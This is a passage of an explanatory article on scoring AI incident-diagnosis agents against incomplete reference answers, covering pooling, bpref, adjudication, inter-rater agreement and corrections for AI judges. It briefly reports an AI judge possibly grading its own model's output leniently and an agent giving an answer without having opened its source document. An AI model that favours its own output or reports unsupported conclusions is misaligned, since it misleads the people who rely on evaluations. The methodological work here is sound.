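A list like this handles differences in wording. For the BEC theft, it could treat "integer overflow" and "arithmetic overflow" as the same cause. It would not help an agent that proposed the checked multiplication, because that is a different remedy from the division check. A keyword rule can also accept wrong answers, such as "this is not a CPU overload", which contains a listed phrase.

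Cai and colleagues' experts also listed the evidence an agent should cite. Evidence and reasoning count for 30 of the 100 points in the smaller set, RCA100. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have omitted valid but less common ways to investigate, so an agent that found the right cause in one of those ways would get too little credit.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, deal with this problem more thoroughly. In one of their 754 cases, a shop's currency service receives no traffic because a routing rule looks for a label that the service's servers lack. The agent has to notice that the service has no working connections (M1). It then has to find the mismatch, either in one configuration file that shows both sides (M4) or by looking up the rule (M2) and the labels (M3) separately. The reference records this as

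M1 and [M4 or (M2 and M3)]

Several tool calls can reveal the same fact, and the scorer gives them equal credit. On average, the reference lists 3.1 acceptable pieces or combinations of evidence for each fact.

To check how many valid routes they had missed, Wang and colleagues then randomly sampled 100 investigations in which a model had named the right cause without collecting all the required evidence. In 95, the model had stopped too early. In the other five, it had established the cause by a valid route that the reference omitted. The 95% interval for that 5% is about 2% to 11%, so the omissions are probably a minor problem for this benchmark.

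For each case, the researchers had stored the responses of 12 diagnostic tools, about 600 for the smaller shop and 1,700 for the larger, and they searched all of them for each fact. But nobody has a complete record of the guards a programmer could write, so the figure is probably higher for remedies.

| Difference between two correct answers | AIOps2025 | Cloud-OpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | accepts listed phrases and similar ones | avoids the problem by giving the agent fixed labels |
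| Route of investigation | gives credit only for listed evidence | gives equal credit for equivalent evidence |
| Place | accepts either end of a connection for network attacks | accepts one component |
| Remedy | does not ask for one | does not ask for one |

### Pooling answers from many agents

Researchers who test search engines have dealt with incomplete references for decades. To score one, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but nobody can read a million documents per query. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of such tests, uses pooling, in which many systems search the same collection and human assessors judge only the documents near the top of each system's results.

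*Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2004) reports that an average TREC collection had about 800,000 documents and that assessors judged 1,000 to 2,000 per query. The usual measures count every unjudged document as irrelevant, so a new search engine gets no credit for finding relevant documents that the assessors did not judge. FLAMES would likewise get no credit for a working guard that InvariantEval does not list.

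One way to check a pool is to take out the documents that only one system contributed and rescore that system. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper write in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* that Justin Zobel ran such experiments in 1998 and found that pools of the top 100 documents allowed fair comparisons on collections of news articles. Other researchers later found bias in larger collections. Lu and colleagues found that pools for some recent web collections, which cover only the top 20 documents, are much less dependable.

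An evaluator of checking agents could pool remedies in the same way. Ten agents that each propose one remedy for each of 100 incidents produce at most 1,000 remedies, and probably far fewer once the evaluator merges duplicates. Experts would judge each distinct remedy once, and the evaluator would add the valid ones to the reference and rescore every agent. The evaluator could also apply Zobel's test by removing the remedies that only one agent proposed and rescoring that agent. If its score falls sharply, the reference would probably be unfair to a new agent.

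### Scores that allow for unjudged answers

Pooling always leaves something unjudged. Suppose an agent ranks five remedies for an incident, and the experts have judged only three of them.

| Rank | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | unjudged |
| 2 | valid |
| 3 | invalid |
| 4 | unjudged |
| 5 | valid |

If the evaluator counts unjudged remedies as invalid, precision is 2 in 5, or 40%. Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref that ignores unjudged items and asks how often a judged invalid item ranks above a valid one:

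bpref = (1/*R*) Σ (1 − *n*/*R*)

Here *R* is the number of items judged valid, and the sum runs over those items. For each one, *n* is the number of items judged invalid that rank above it, up to a maximum of *R*. In the example, *R* is 2. The valid remedy at rank 2 has no invalid remedy above it and contributes 1, while the one at rank 5 has one invalid remedy above it and contributes 1/2. The score is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75.

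Buckley and Voorhees tested a variant of bpref by deleting TREC judgements at random and ranking the search systems again. On one collection, the ranking stayed close to the original (a correlation above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order) until only a quarter of the judgements remained. On the noisiest collection, it stayed that close until half remained. The usual measures were generally less stable.

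The gaps in a reference taken from a post-mortem depend on what the investigator was trained to notice and had the power to fix, so random deletion is a mild test. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues (2007) studied judgements that were biased against some systems. They automatically built a fairer set from the biased one, and this gave more accurate evaluations than bpref, especially when the bias was strong.

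Ignoring unjudged answers can also make a score too high. Buckley and Voorhees warn that an unusual system might retrieve more irrelevant documents that no assessor has seen, and bpref would not count these against it. An agent that proposes many strange and useless guards could benefit in the same way. When an agent gives only one answer per incident, there is no ranking for bpref to score.

Another approach is to report how much the missing judgements could matter. Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, introduced a measure that makes this easy. It assumes that someone reading down the list moves on to the next item with probability *p*:

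rank-biased precision = (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(*i* − 1)

The sum covers the ranks *i* of the valid items. With *p* = 0.5, the five remedies above have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.03125. The two remedies known to be valid give a score of 0.28. If the unjudged remedies and anything the agent might have listed below the five were also valid, the score would be 0.88. The difference between the unrounded scores, 0.59, is called the residual.

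Both ends of that range are unlikely, because unjudged answers are rarely all invalid or all valid. Park's *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* derives the distribution of the score when every unjudged document has the same probability of being relevant. For checking agents, experts can estimate that probability by reviewing a random sample of the unjudged answers.

### How to run the review

Expert review of answers that did not match is called adjudication. A reasonable procedure is:

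1. Collect the answers from all the agents and merge those that describe the same remedy.
2. Remove the agents' names and anything else that identifies them, then shuffle the answers.
3. Include some matched answers, and don't tell the reviewers which ones matched.
4. Have two reviewers separately judge each answer against the stated conditions for a valid remedy.
5. Send their disagreements, and a random sample of their agreements, to a third reviewer.

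Reviewers who know which agent wrote an answer may favour a product they like or one that their employer sells. Removing the agent's name may not prevent this, because some models have a recognisable style. The evaluator could also rewrite all the answers in a common format.

The review includes matched answers because reviewers who see only unmatched ones will expect most of them to be wrong. Matched answers also need checking because they can be invalid. For example, FLAMES reproduced the InvariantEval guard for Inverse Finance, but that guard would have blocked most ordinary use.

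The reviewers need the post-mortem's account of what happened, but it is better to hide its recommended remedy until they have given their verdicts. Otherwise they may judge how closely an answer resembles the recommendation.

### Errors that two raters shared

In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) show why the third reviewer should also see agreements. They built an AI assistant that diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and injected ten faults into a test installation. Two raters scored each of the assistant's ten reports on correctness, supporting evidence and whether an engineer could carry out the fixes as written. This produced 30 scores, or "cells".

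The raters gave the same score in 25 cells (83.3%). Cohen's kappa was only 0.36 because most cells received full marks, which raised its estimate of chance agreement to about 74%. Gwet's AC1, a related measure designed for such lopsided scores, was 0.81, based on estimated chance agreement of about 12%.

A practising on-call engineer then reviewed the scores and changed nine cells, including all five on which the raters had disagreed. In the other four, the engineer lowered scores that both raters had set at full marks (though the published score table marks five such cells). In one, the assistant told the user to look for a missing software image in Amazon's registry, although the image came from a different registry, Docker Hub. In another, it recommended checking the connection to Vault, a system for storing passwords, although its evidence never mentioned Vault.

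If the engineer had reviewed only the disagreements, four of the 25 agreed scores would have stayed too high, and neither kappa nor AC1 would have shown it. But one engineer made all the changes, so the study can't show whether another would have made the same ones.

The review also assessed causes and fixes separately. Senja and colleagues report that the assistant named the right cause in all ten scenarios, but two of its ten sets of fixes got the lowest mark. Scoring only the causes would not have revealed these poor fixes.

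### A worked correction

An evaluator can correct a precision score with a modest review of the unmatched answers. Suppose an agent proposes one remedy for each of 100 incidents, and 30 match the reference. If all 30 are valid, true precision lies between 30% and 100%, depending on how many of the other 70 are also valid.

Experts review a random 35 of the 70 unmatched answers and find that 21 (60%) are valid. If the same share of all 70 is valid, the estimate is

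30 + 70 × 21/35 = 72

or a precision of 72%. The standard error of the 60% is

√[(1 − 35/70) × 0.6 × 0.4 / 34] ≈ 0.059

The first factor accounts for the experts' review of half of the unmatched answers, which leaves only the other half uncertain. For all 70 answers, the standard error is about 4.2 answers. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an approximate 95% interval of 64% to 80%.

The review also tightens the limits on precision that don't depend on statistics. The evaluator now knows of 51 valid answers and 14 invalid ones, so precision on these outputs must be between 51% and 86%. Label coverage is about 30/72, or 42%, so fewer than half of the agent's valid remedies matched the reference.

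The range of 64% to 80% applies only to these 100 outputs. If the incidents were a random sample of those the agent will face, the interval for the agent's precision on future incidents would be about 60% to 84%. A benchmark built from published post-mortems is not a random sample, so even this wider interval may be too narrow.

The calculation also assumes that every match is valid. If the experts checked ten of the 30 matches and rejected one, the estimated number of valid matches would fall from 30 to 27, and precision from 72% to 69%.

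The 35 answers must be chosen at random. If the experts picked the most promising ones, 60% would be too high for the rest. The evaluator also needs a separate sample for each agent, because label coverage can differ between them. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, experts reviewing 35 unmatched answers from each agent would find about 30 valid ones for agent A and eight for agent B, a difference easily large enough to reveal the mistake.

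### Two experts and two AI judges

The interval accounts for random variation in the sample but not for differences between reviewers, which can be larger. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of AI agents on 12 past software failures in Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. For each failure, the agents produced a timeline of events and three ranked explanations.

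Two of the company's engineers and two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, gave 60 ratings each. They scored the 36 explanations for correctness and the 12 timelines separately for usefulness and clutter. The raters did not see how the system had ranked the explanations or which agents had contributed to them. The researchers counted a case as solved if at least one of its explanations scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

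One engineer's ratings gave nine solved cases and the other's gave four. The stricter engineer accepted no explanation that the more lenient one had rejected, so they seem to have differed mainly in their threshold for accepting an explanation. Seegers and colleagues point out that a study with one expert would have reported only one of these numbers. GPT's ratings gave five solved cases and Claude's gave nine.

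| Pair of raters | Same score for an explanation | Same verdict on a case |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient and strict engineer | 31% | 7 of 12 |
| Lenient engineer and GPT | 25% | 8 of 12 |
| Lenient engineer and Claude | 28% | 12 of 12 |
| Strict engineer and GPT | 39% | 9 of 12 |
| Strict engineer and Claude | 31% | 7 of 12 |

An evaluator who hired only the lenient engineer would choose Claude as the judge, while one who hired only the strict engineer would choose GPT. The same Claude model also wrote the explanations, so its lenient grading may be partly due to a bias toward its own output.

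The AI judges rarely gave an explanation the same score as an engineer, but the engineers rarely agreed with each other either. When several scores are defensible, a judge shouldn't be expected to reproduce one expert's score. The evaluator could instead accept any verdict that at least one expert gave. By that standard, Claude made no mistakes on the 12 cases and GPT made one, when it rejected an explanation that both engineers accepted.

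This standard is too forgiving on its own, because a judge could pass by always siding with the most lenient expert. Claude did that on all five disputed cases, while GPT accepted two. The evaluator should publish the results on disputed cases separately and give the agent's score as a range, here four to nine cases out of 12.

Agreement on one kind of question may not carry over to another. When judging whether the timelines were cluttered, Claude agreed with each engineer less often than expected by chance.

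The study also compared the engineers' verdicts with an automatic matching rule that checked whether an explanation pointed to code the real fix had changed. In 11 of the 12 cases, at least one explanation pointed to the right module or a more specific location, but in three of those 11, neither engineer accepted any of the explanations. In the twelfth case, no explanation matched, but both engineers accepted the top one. The real fix in that case had changed 17 files, which made it hard to match by location. If the engineers had reviewed only the unmatched case, they would have raised the score and missed the three cases where the rule had wrongly counted a match.

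This kind of review corrects the matching rule but does little to add to the reference answers. The engineers read the real fix first, and an explanation could score 4 or 5 only if it identified the same defect. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that other valid fixes may exist. To find them, reviewers would have to judge whether a proposal would have prevented the failure, even if it didn't resemble the real fix.

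### Correcting an AI judge's errors

AI judges can read every answer, while experts may have time for only a few dozen, but the judges depend on what the evaluator shows them. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two leading models scored a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, even though the agent had never opened the document on which its answer depended. Flynt's own scorer, which checks the agent's recorded actions against rules that a person has approved, gave it 0. That score doesn't prove the answer was false, but a judge that sees only the answer can't tell whether the agent had evidence for it.

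If experts label some of the same answers, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Let *A* be the share of all answers that the judge accepts, with *c* and *f* again the shares of valid and invalid answers it accepts. Rearranging the earlier formula for measured precision gives the true share of valid answers:

*P* = (*A* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

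To continue the worked example, suppose an AI judge reads all 70 unmatched answers and accepts 49 of them (70%). Among the 35 that the experts reviewed, it accepts 19 of the 21 valid answers (90.5%) and 5 of the 14 invalid ones (35.7%). The formula gives

(0.700 − 0.357) / (0.905 − 0.357) ≈ 0.63

or about 44 valid answers among the 70. With the 30 matches, precision is 74%.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, corrects the total more directly. In the reviewed sample of 35 answers, the judge accepted 24 and the experts accepted 21, a difference of three. At that rate, the judge accepted an estimated six too many of the 70 answers, so the corrected count is 49 − 6 = 43 and precision is 73%.

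Combining the judge's verdicts with the experts' review narrowed the interval only slightly, from about 8 points either side of the estimate to about 7. If the judge had made only two errors on the 35 reviewed answers, one in each direction, instead of seven, the interval would have been about 4 points either side. An AI judge therefore saves expert time only if it usually agrees with the experts.

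When the judge is weak, the Rogan–Gladen formula is more sensitive to small changes in the share of answers accepted. For Gemini-3.1-pro on the no-go reports in DMAIC-Bench, *c* and *f* were only 16 points apart, so a one-point change in that share moves the corrected estimate by about six points. For GPT-6-astra, the gap was 50 points, so the same change moves the estimate by two points.

An evaluator can take *c* and *f* from an earlier study and apply the formula without new expert labels, but this fails if the judge treats the new answers differently, for example because its own model wrote them. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by using expert labels on a random sample of the new answers.

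Neither method shows which expert is right. In the truck study, Claude's verdicts implied that the agents had solved 75% of the cases. That figure stays at 75% when corrected with the lenient engineer's verdicts but falls to 33% when corrected with the strict engineer's.

### Remedies that nobody proposed

Pooling and review cover only the remedies that someone has thought of. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, and they solve it with capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many turn up in a second catch. If few of the fish in the second catch are marked, the lake probably holds many more than they have caught.

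For an incident, two teams could separately list every valid remedy they can find. If the first team lists *n*₁, the second lists *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If one team lists six remedies, the other lists five, and three are on both lists, *N* is 10. Together the teams have found eight different remedies, so about two are still missing.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that each team is equally likely to find each remedy. Neither assumption is likely to be true for incidents. For BEC, almost any two programmers would think of SafeMath, while few would notice that a cap at the total supply also works. Obvious remedies appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

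The error can be serious. Suppose an incident has ten valid remedies. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the four obvious ones and a 20% chance of finding each of the six obscure ones. On average, each team lists 4.8 remedies, and the lists share about 3.5. From these averages, the formula gives about 6.6 remedies in total. Together, the teams have found about six, so the evaluator would conclude that their combined list was nearly complete when about four remedies were still missing.

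Two AI agents trained on the same post-mortems would probably have this problem even more. If one team looks only at the code and the other only at operations, however, their lists may barely overlap, which would make the estimate far too high. Counting two wordings of one remedy as different remedies also inflates the estimate. A third team lets the evaluator check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others, but it can't reveal remedies that all the teams are bad at finding.

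The estimate is usually safest to use as a warning. If the teams looked for the same kinds of remedy and merged their duplicates, a high estimate means the reference probably needs more work. A low estimate is weak evidence that the reference is complete.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a published score only if the evaluator explains how the reference and the review produced it. The table gives entries for the worked example, with details invented where necessary.

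| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Authors of the reference | Two outside engineers, who took one remedy per incident from the company's post-mortem |
| Matching rule | An answer matches if it uses the same mechanism at the same place, whatever its wording |
| Review sample | 35 of 70 unmatched answers and 10 of 30 matched ones, chosen at random; two reviewers, blind to the agent and to which answers had matched |
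| Result of the review | 21 of the 35 unmatched answers valid; all 10 matched answers valid |
| Bounds before the review | 30% to 100%, if all the matches are valid |
| Corrected precision | 72%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 80% for these outputs |
| Same answer on all five runs | 22% of incidents |
| Match with the reference on all five runs | 9% of incidents |
| Valid answer on all five runs | 55% of incidents |

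If an AI judge applies the matching rule, the evaluator should also name the model, publish its instructions and give its error rates on the expert-labelled sample. For the human reviewers, the evaluator should report how often they agreed before any discussion.

The last row of the table takes the most work because someone has to judge the unmatched answers from every run. But agents repeat answers, so reviewers need to judge each distinct remedy for an incident only once. If the evaluator publishes the remedies with their verdicts, the next evaluator can add the valid remedies to the reference instead of paying experts to review them again.
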